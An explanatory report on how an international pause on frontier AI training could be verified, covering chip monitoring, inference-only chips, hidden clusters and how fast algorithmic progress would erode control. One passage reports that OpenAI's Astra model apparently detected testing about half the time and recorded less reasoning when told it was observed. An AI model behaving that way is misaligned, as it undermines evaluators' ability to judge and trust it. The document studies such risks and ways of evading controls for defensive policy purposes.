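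Governments would next register existing clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s and move their chips into monitored facilities. At 40% of capacity, 16 H100s take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, six months to perform 10^23 and five years to perform 10^24, so an owner just below the limit could break the main ban only very slowly. None of the other seven proposals requires this consolidation. Consolidation makes chips easier to watch and lets inspectors cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

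Inside the facilities, inspectors would check how owners use the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list tamper-proof cameras, meters on the power supply and network, and security features on the chips themselves. Inspectors could also rerun declared work. A developer would save copies of a model at regular intervals during training, and inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the calculations and compare the results. If the developer had faked 5% of the intervals, checking 60 would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time. Rerunning work can't reveal what the developer never declared, so inspectors would still need the meters. If inspectors couldn't be sure what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off, and they would check that it stayed off.

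For new production, inspectors would follow each chip from the fabrication plant through testing and packaging to a monitored facility. Any plant they could not track would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could do this today, or halt production altogether if tracking failed, because so few companies make advanced chips and memory.

The agreement would also restrict research that makes frontier AI more capable or helps people evade the checks, such as work on spreading a training run over many small sites. Governments would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling access to their existing models.

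### Checking limits on research

Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chip controls and research limits depend on each other. If governments controlled only chips, better algorithms and data would continue to make models more capable. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster the agreement would monitor, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

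Small experiments are not enough to advance frontier AI. Many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one, and several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. Researchers therefore need larger clusters to learn whether an idea matters, and inspectors are more likely to find those. The relevant experts are also few, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands.

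Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance, in four groups. The first is for finding secret projects, through whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, interviews and international search warrants. The second is for organizations that have declared themselves, and could include resident auditors and AI systems that review code for forbidden research. The third is for checking what registered chips are doing. The last is for stopping the spread of algorithms, data and AI systems that can do research themselves, which is more prevention than verification.

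Several of these verification methods have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A US program for reporting financial crime pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other methods are much less ready. Companies already use AI to check code for bugs, but a treaty would need AI reviewers that recognize forbidden research, resist attempts to trick them and don't sabotage the inspection.

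Scher guesses that a ban would cut the world's effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. He may also assume too large a role for human researchers, since AI systems may do most AI research by the time any treaty takes effect. A hidden copy of a model is harder to find than a person, but close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of scientists.

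### The hardwired pause

Under the Scher agreement, chips that can train frontier models would stay in service, and inspectors would have to keep monitoring them. Another proposal would gradually replace those chips. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired" pause. Two of the co-authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus and argued for it in Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen.

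Governments would first stop the production of training-capable chips. Manufacturers would make inference-only chips instead, which run approved models quickly but are of no practical use for training new ones. As the new chips arrived, owners would retire their older ones. The pause would last about ten years, or longer if training methods improved slowly. Researchers who needed training-capable chips for open scientific work might still use some in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

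An inference-only chip leaves out or restricts operations that training needs. To train a model, a chip has to calculate how to change the model's internal numbers and then store the new values. The most extreme design builds an approved model's numbers into the circuit, so nobody can change them.

AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one such chip, the HC1, on which the Toronto company Taalas has built a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Taalas claimed that it produced text 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200 running the same model, but nobody had published an independent test. The chip can also hold small add-ons that adjust the model's behavior, which must be trained on other hardware. The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so governments might be able to block training-capable chips by restricting those two steps without blocking chips like this one.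 It is still unknown whether the design would be economical for a frontier model, which is far larger.

Companies have had little reason to buy chips that can run only one model, because a better model soon replaces it. A pause in frontier training would remove that problem, so Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday expect the chips to become more attractive, which would also give chipmakers something to sell during the pause.

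Inference-only chips could still help a cheater train a model. Training by trial and error involves a lot of inference, so the cheater could generate practice material on inference-only chips and reserve a smaller stock of training-capable chips for the training. The material would have to come from an approved model instead of the one in training, which would make it less useful, but the cheater would still need less forbidden hardware.

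The plan is also most vulnerable at the start. Manufacturers need time to produce the new chips, and until then inspectors would have to make sure that millions of old ones were doing only inference. Fithian admits that the tools for this are still in development, but he argues that cheating would have to happen on an enormous scale. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. To go well beyond Astra, a cheater would need to run hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and convince everyone that the chips were doing something else.

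### Finding hidden capacity

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the work of enforcement into three problems:

- **Preventing escape:** stopping owners from using monitored chips for forbidden training.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored facility.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips that nobody declared.

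They expect the third task, finding hidden sites, to break down first as dangerous training requires less hardware. Inspectors can watch monitored chips and track new ones individually, so those tasks become more expensive but don't fundamentally change. Finding a hidden site requires telling it apart from ordinary buildings, which gets harder as the site gets smaller.

Epoch AI used public permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips. It looked only for large and visible sites, so a government could find many more. It also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

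Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In the test behind this figure, software searching satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Cooling equipment makes the larger sites recognizable, because 10,000 H100s need large cooling towers or chiller plants, which would look strange beside such a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the coolers look like those on a hospital or supermarket.

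The next table combines these findings with a calculation of how long hidden chips would take to do forbidden training. As in the earlier example, each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but runs at 40% of that capacity.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach the 10^24 ban | Time to perform 3.5 × 10^26 operations | Visible signs, without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 270 years | None: fits in a 12-meter container |
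| 1,000 | 29 days | 27 years | Coolers like those on many buildings |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2.7 years | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 100 days | A very large site that is hard to hide |

A government could therefore break the Scher agreement's ban in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss, but secretly repeating a frontier run there would take too long to be useful. Since developers have already trained models with far more than 10^24 operations, the first violations would probably not be catastrophic. Violations would become more dangerous as algorithms improved.

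Deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. They also warn that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study based on public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Krueger, another author of the hardwired pause, is much more confident. He writes that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. That would leave about 20,000 of the 20.2 million, and a cheater who had all of them would need 500 days to perform 3.5 × 10^26 operations. If a million chips were missing, a cheater with a tenth of them could finish in 100 days.

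The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, because Krueger assumes that governments would use their legal powers, while Epoch AI had only public sources. Fithian points out that AI chips leave long paper trails because companies declare expensive equipment to reduce their taxes. That is a good reason to expect a thorough count of commercial chips in the United States, but a weaker reason to expect one of chips smuggled to another country or bought by a state for a secret project.

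If governments could track all new production, the search for hidden chips would be hard mainly at the beginning, because nobody could add to the hidden stock afterward and some of it would wear out.

### Which tools exist and which are untested

Fully switching off a facility needs no new technology, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort that makes control of registered chips possible. The difficulty is in letting owners keep using their chips while proving that they are not training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* names three measures, of which at least one would have to work before its author would be confident that such checks could substantially slow training:

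- Owners prove that approved work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation, or account for the use of their memory to the same standard.
- The operator wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a partly trained model.
- Inspectors recompute enough of the chips' output to leave less than 0.01% of it available for hidden messages. Chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, so this would nearly cut them off from one another.

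The author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these levels.

| Tool | State of development |
|---|---|
| Switching off chips or whole facilities | Available now |
| Satellite detection above 10 megawatts | Tested on known sites, not on concealed ones |
| Tracing chips to their owners | Epoch AI traced 78% from public sources |
| Resident inspectors and paid whistleblowers | In long use in other fields |
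| Rerunning declared training | Designed, but not in use between rival states |
| Proof that existing chips do only inference | No known prototype meets the standard above |
| Inference-only chips | One small model, with the maker's own test results |
| AI review of research code | Related products exist for finding bugs |

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24 by the Safe AI Forum, examines how the two countries could turn shared commitments into claims that each can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. Examples would be inspectors, mathematical evidence about a training run and controls built into hardware, respectively. It finds that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that governments and companies would have to help test them before anyone could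 identify arrangements that both countries would accept.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after one caught the other cheating. A camera that satisfies an American inspector may look like an espionage device to a Chinese one, and it might serve both purposes.

### Secret military sites

Scher's first concern is a government that runs a secret project with good security. Anthropic conceded much of this problem when it called for a pause mechanism in June 2026. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the company's view that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

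This comparison seems right for a small run but less convincing for a frontier one. A secret project with 100,000 chips would need a large building, about 100 megawatts of power and a staff who all kept quiet, and it would have to obtain the chips before inspectors began tracking production. A project with 10,000 chips is more plausible, but at current efficiency it would be slow, which would give other governments more time to discover it.

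Known military data centers that are closed to foreign inspectors pose a separate problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand inspections of any facility at short notice, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so there is little experience to show whether a powerful state would open a sensitive site. Governments might instead agree to limit the number of chips at each closed site and count them as they enter. A site with 1,000 H100s would take 27 years to complete the frontier run in the table.

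*AI breakout time* argues that the capability level at which a pause begins also affects how quickly a cheater could succeed. Existing models help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than the fifth before it. A pause that starts earlier leaves any secret project further from its goal.

### Refusal and defection

The study of a hardwired pause assumes that the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can verify that the other has. Holliday says it did not cover a full ten-year pause without China. Fithian thinks other countries could withhold equipment to slow a superpower that refused, but that this would be much harder than reaching an agreement. The chip export controls support both points, since they have left China with far less computing power but have not prevented it from training competitive models.

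The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* treats the history of nuclear weapons as a reason to expect a pause to fail. It notes that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credits American military protection more than the treaty for the restraint of others. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday conclude from the same history that an agreement is worth trying. The record suggests that a treaty can help states that want restraint to maintain it, but gives less reason to think that one could stop a determined major power.

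A state might also sign and cheat. The three authors answer that governments would be in a repeated game, in which a short-term gain from cheating could cost them more later. Suppose a government gets a yearly benefit *c* from keeping the agreement, *d* from cheating unnoticed and *p* from the race that follows once others find out. It values next year's benefits at a fraction *w* of this year's. If others take *k* years to discover the cheating, keeping the agreement is at least as good as long as

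*w*^*k* ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *p*)

With invented values of 3 for *c*, 5 for *d* and 1 for *p*, the right side is 0.5. A government that values next year at 90% of this year would comply if others could discover cheating within six years. A less patient government that values next year at 70% of this year would also comply, but only if others could discover cheating within one year.

But the calculation assumes that the game continues after the cheater is caught. If a government cheated and built a superintelligence it could control, it might gain a lead that no later penalty could cancel. If nobody could control the superintelligence, cheating would harm that government too. Whether a government complies may then depend less on its patience than on which of these outcomes it expects.

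### Concentrated power and lost benefits

A pause would protect the companies that already have the best models from new competitors. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge this and want regulators to stop those companies from exploiting their position. Otherwise, the public could pay monopoly prices for the same few models for ten years.

The power of the enforcers is a more serious worry. An authority able to search data centers, license chips and watch researchers everywhere might misuse what it learned, or keep the pause in force after it was no longer justified. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, raised a similar objection to Amodei's milder proposals for regulation. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the regulator the single point of failure in those proposals.

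The design of the rules can reduce this danger. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* observes that limits on computing power would apply equally to every frontier company, whereas officials who judge the safety of each model could use their discretion to punish a company they dislike. Inspectors from several rival states would also find it harder to abuse their powers together than one national agency would. Neither measure determines when the pause should end. The Scher agreement ties the end of the pause to safety, and a dispute over whether that condition had been met could last for years.

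A pause on training would leave today's AI products available. 80,000 Hours points out that businesses could keep finding uses for existing models, which might still transform science and medicine. But a pause might delay a cure for a disease by several years, and patients would suffer as a result. Amodei (2026) gives such lost benefits as one of three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The others are the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and Amodei's belief that companies can build it safely.

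That belief matters most for weighing the benefits and drawbacks of a pause, because if careful companies can make the risk very small without stopping, a ten-year pause gives up large benefits for little extra safety. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that researchers probably need many years to learn how to align a superintelligence, and that the American lead over China is much too short to give them that time. He wants the United States to pause AI research at once, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as possible only if the talks fail.

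### The company pauses of 2026

Anthropic promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous. In February 2026 it withdrew the unconditional form of that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic explained that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, the Los Angeles Times reported. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

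Both companies nevertheless delayed some training in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI also stopped its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reported in mid-September that training had resumed.

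Safety testers examined Astra but had no power over its release. 80,000 Hours reports that the model could tell it was being tested around half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Anthropic's delay became widely known on November 30, when *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on Amodei's essay. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares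 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's model estimates that, with Anthropic's other research continuing, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (he thinks this is slightly too low). He expects a longer delay from Anthropic's new rule of waiting 14 days before using a more capable model to help develop future ones. If Anthropic kept to this rule throughout the period of rapid progress he expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These are model forecasts, but they show why the length of a pause in one activity can be a poor measure of the time gained.

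Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can confirm the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in an October 26 filing that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could have brought legal penalties, so the delay was probably real. But a competitor can't use the filing to check whether training has stopped today.

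| | OpenAI, summer 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Proposed verified pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI | Anthropic | Governments, by agreement |
| What stops | Some training, including the largest run | Pretraining of one model | All training above a threshold |
| How long | A few weeks | At least six weeks | About ten years, or until developers can build superintelligence safely |
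| Who checks | No outside check of the pause reported | No independent check of the dates reported | Inspectors whom the parties accept |
| What rivals do | Remain free to train | Google released four models by November 18 | Stop as well, if they are covered |

Freedom Bunker reports that Google's releases began in mid-October, so they were probably not a response to the delay, which Anthropic did not announce widely until the end of November. They do show that a competitor continued its releases while Anthropic waited. 80,000 Hours expects the disadvantage of pausing to grow as AI takes over AI research, because a rival could then do several months' work during a one-month pause.

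A national government could close part of the gap without waiting for a treaty. AI Futures Project proposes a temporary rule that companies use computing power only to serve outside customers, with auditors inside each company to check. It thinks the United States could begin with little preparation. Companies could still stockpile training data and find cheaper ways to run their models. The rule would not bind Chinese developers, but it might slow them indirectly, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less advanced.

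### Where governments stand

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to a pause. Nautilus reported in the autumn that both had refused to slow AI through regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times, President Trump in September dismissed warnings about AI, said existing American laws were enough and insisted that the country stay ahead of China. The White House has since backed a voluntary agreement for companies to accept outside scrutiny and arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

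In June, Amodei's company said the world should have the option of a temporary pause. He now asks Congress for narrower rules. Companies would assess risks and admit independent evaluators, and the government could block unacceptably dangerous models. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

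In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Krueger interprets the November elections as support for a pause, because voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on data centers. Many of those voters may have cared more about electricity prices or nearby construction, but Krueger also cites polls in which Americans of all parties favor a pause.

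Chinese views are harder to judge from public sources. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to reports that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing days before it called for a slowdown. The commentary doesn't represent the Chinese government, but it points to a suspicion that American negotiators would have to overcome. The hotline would let the two governments report accidents to each other, but it wouldn't let either check what the other is training.

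## Models of how long control of chips would last

With today's methods, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need 27 years to repeat a frontier training run. That time gets shorter every year, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation required falls threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). How long chip control would last depends mainly on this yearly rate, and published estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold.

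### The decay formula

Let *F* be the number of chips that a dangerous training run needs today, *C* the largest cluster that a violator can keep hidden, and *g* the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After *t* years the run needs *F*/*g*^*t* chips. Control fails once that number has fallen to *C*, and solving *F*/*g*^*t* = *C* for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*F*/*C*) / ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *F* is 100,000 and *C* is 1,000, the violator starts with a hundredth of the chips required, and ln(100) is about 4.6. Dividing by ln(3), which is about 1.1, gives 4.2 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for a larger hidden cluster.

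| Yearly progress (*g*) | Years of control, 1,000 hidden chips | Years of control, 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Even if no hidden cluster has more than 1,000 chips, a pause can therefore last ten years only if progress is no faster than about 1.6-fold a year. Most estimates of recent progress are well above that.

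The value of *F* is also a guess. A run with 100,000 chips is roughly today's frontier, and nobody knows how many more chips a catastrophically dangerous model would take. If it took ten times as many, control would last 2.1 years longer at *g* = 3 and about seven months longer at *g* = 60. If a violator started from a stolen frontier model and that saved nine-tenths of the computation, control would end earlier by the same amounts.

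### How researchers estimate the yearly rate

Policy papers most often put algorithmic progress at threefold a year. That figure comes from a statistical analysis of language models released between 2012 and 2023, which fits an equation relating a model's performance to its size, training data and release date. Any improvement that size and data can't explain counts as algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year from the same period of research.

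Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that the equation assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated. The estimate also leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason or use tools, and these have recently brought large gains.

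Another approach does not use the equation. The researcher picks a score on a set of tests, finds the models that reached it with less computation than any before them, and fits a line through those models over time. The slope shows how many times less computation is needed each year to reach that score. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this at a series of test scores for models from 2023 to 2025. The slopes ranged from about twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. Their median was 16-fold, while an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

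A commenter objected that such scattered results suggested an unreliable method, and blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of computation for their ability. Scher removed both models and still got results of 16 and 44. The commenter then withdrew the second objection, but the first still stands. Scher prefers an overall estimate of 20, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 200.

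Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried both approaches and trusted the lines less because they can imply implausibly fast progress. In one of their examples, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the computation, which would imply progress of 5^12, or over 200 million-fold, a year.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Range | Method |
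|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited figure, 2012–2023 data | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Statistical model, pretraining only |
| Ho and colleagues, main result | 6 | 2 to 50 | Statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues, check | 10 | 2 to 400 | Lines through the cheapest models |
| Scher, median | 16 | Not given | Lines through the cheapest models |
| Scher, weighted average | 57 | Not given | Lines through the cheapest models |
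| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | Judgment from all the evidence |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three further figures, all 3 or 4. They agree less than they seem to, because one measures training computation, one is a guess by Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of running models. Epoch AI's guess of 10 seems the most reasonable single figure. If 1,000 chips are hidden, it gives two years of control, and the ends of its range give 6.6 and 1.2 years.

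The higher rates also differ in what they measure, because Scher looked at catch-up, meaning how little computation developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached. Followers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, the small model kept 97% of the large model's performance with 3% of its computation. If a pause began before anyone built a dangerous model, a violator would have none to copy and would have to reach the capability first, so the lower rates are probably the better guide. Catch-up rates apply if a dangerous model already exists, or if the goal is to stop others from matching today's best models.

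### Unequal chips, longer runs and breakout time

The formula assumes that the hidden chips are as good as the ones they replace and that the violator trains for the same length of time. The first assumption is reasonable only if governments control new production. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hardware for a given price improves about 1.3-fold a year. If a violator could keep buying better chips, algorithmic progress of 3-fold a year would become combined progress of 3.9-fold, and control would last 3.4 years instead of 4.2. If production stopped and a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year, control would last 4.6 years.

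Training for longer gives a violator a limited advantage. A one-year run needs only about a quarter as many chips as a 100-day run. At *g* = 3, a violator with 1,000 chips could start the longer run after 3.0 years instead of 4.2, but would finish only about five months earlier. The longer run would also use older methods and give inspectors more time to find it.

Breakout time is arms controllers' term for how long a violator needs to succeed after deciding to cheat. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. An AI agreement could use the same standard, which would be stricter than the formula. Suppose governments need a year to find a secret project and respond. With 1,000 hidden chips, the breakout time falls below a year after 3.0 years at *g* = 3, and after 10 months at *g* = 60. With 10,000 hidden chips at *g* = 3, it falls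 below a year after 11 months.

### Whether a pause would slow progress

All these rates come from a period when companies spent heavily on research and ever larger training runs. If progress depends on that spending, a pause would reduce *g*.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested where past gains in efficiency came from. An earlier analysis had found that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they did not test added a further gain of less than tenfold. Most of the rest seems to come from methods that bring larger gains in larger training runs. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It was 7.9 times as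 efficient as its predecessor at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one.

They estimate that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data account for 88% of the gains, measured in logarithms. The benefits of both changes vary with scale, so much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions may have been companies using a few inventions in ever larger runs. A pause would stop runs from growing, and repeating old methods at a fixed size would not reduce the number of chips needed.

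It would be a mistake to plan on a 100-fold gain over 11 years, or about 1.5-fold a year, which would be slow enough for a ten-year pause. The experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, while 1,000 H100s can perform more than a million times as many in 100 days, so a hidden site could already benefit from most methods that need scale. Epoch AI also notes that the reconstruction extends the results across five orders of magnitude. It adds that models improved in the year before its analysis without much growth in training computation, which better training data would explain more easily.

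*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the source of Scher's figure that the experiments behind half of 36 innovations needed no more than eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they rearranged calculations without changing the results. Among the others, the computation used grew 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which is still few enough to hide. Barnett counted only experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, so he missed failures and many later tests at larger scale. Researchers who were short of chips, however, would look for ideas that need less computation.

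DeepSeek's V3 model may be an example. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), it took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for a Meta model that was no more capable. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and it doesn't include the chip-hours used for the research behind the model.

Economic models give different results because they rest on different assumptions. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that computation for experiments drives algorithmic progress. Halving the growth of computation would then halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test it with data from AI companies. Extra researchers could easily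 make up for missing chips in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

Chip limits alone might therefore slow progress a little or a lot, and legal limits on research would slow it further. How long control lasts is inversely proportional to ln(*g*), which measures the speed of progress. For control to last ten years against 1,000 hidden chips, that speed has to fall by 58% if *g* is now 3, by 80% if it is 10 and by 89% if it is 60.

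Scher guesses that a ban would leave 1% to 10% of the present research effort. If speed fell in proportion, the cut would be enough at all of these rates. But speed might fall by less, because researchers often duplicate one another's work and the most committed might be the ones who carried on in secret. If a tenfold cut in effort reduced speed only threefold, every duration in the table would triple, so two years would become six and 1.1 years would become 3.4.

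### Distributed training and longer inference

Distributed training lets separate sites share one run, because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before they combine their changes. *C* in the formula is then the total across all hidden sites that can work together. With no loss of efficiency, ten sites of 1,000 chips each would cut the duration of control at *g* = 3 from 4.2 years to 2.1. With half the efficiency lost, control would last 2.7 years.

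Barnett writes that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the permitted size of a cluster, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns. A lower size limit would force inspectors to track many more owners, and a skilled violator might disguise the traffic. Companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on the technique, so a ban on that research would do more good before the methods mature.

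Inference scaling lets developers avoid limits on training by making a model more capable through longer work on each problem, without training a larger one. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that this undermines laws that rely on training thresholds, such as the European Union's presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. He wrote when reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were producing disappointing results. Companies have continued to make very large runs, so training limits still restrict something they want to do.

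### AI systems that do AI research

The formula treats *g* as constant, but AI systems could raise it by doing the research themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

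The argument depends on *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, greater efficiency also means more AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The cited estimates put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If nothing else held research back, its pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. At ten times the pace of *g* = 3, a violator could close a 100-fold gap in chips in five months.

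Even if the pace of progress increased gradually, starting at 3 and doubling every year, control would last two years instead of 4.2.

A shortage of computing power may prevent such an explosion. Chan and colleagues write that the limited data rule one out if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and nobody knows whether they must. Epoch AI's author thinks the evidence on scale makes an explosion less likely, but not impossible. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could eventually run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. A violator's hidden site would have far fewer chips and would need some of them for experiments, so it would run short of computing power sooner than a company would.

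The greater danger during a pause might be research on chips that governments know about. A company could obey a ban on large training runs while using thousands of copies of its best model to look for better algorithms, and metering the chips would not distinguish this from ordinary inference. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the models were working on, or allow only models that can't do such research.

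### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Many of these problems are on Barnett's list of 15 ways to lose the option of restraint, and he rated how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Existing chips become untraceable; new production becomes untraceable | Owners defeat the monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new methods and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research limits | |
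| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can survive on their own | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Governments can change their minds about inspections, but nobody can erase knowledge of an algorithm or prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. Political obstacles look like the largest today, yet he rates three of the five as reversible.

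In Barnett's analysis, eight of the pathways could lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model. Six of those eight, along with company influence and weak enforcement, would make governments more likely to refuse inspections or make a refusal more harmful. Some of the pathways also form a loop. If research limits fail, algorithms improve, which lets someone train a dangerous model with fewer chips. A model that can do AI research makes research limits harder to enforce.

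These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and he gives no probabilities. Some are open to dispute. For example, losing track of production might be more reversible than he suggests, because a new chip plant takes years to build and is easy to see. His advice to act early doesn't depend on the exact ratings, because governments could pass a point of no return without noticing. Nobody can measure how many untracked chips would be too many, or know what a model will be able to do before someone trains it.

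### From training to inference

The formula stops being useful once a dangerous model exists. A violator then needs only enough chips to run it, perhaps eight instead of 100,000. That is fewer than the smallest cluster the Scher agreement would register. At that rate, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could run 125 copies.

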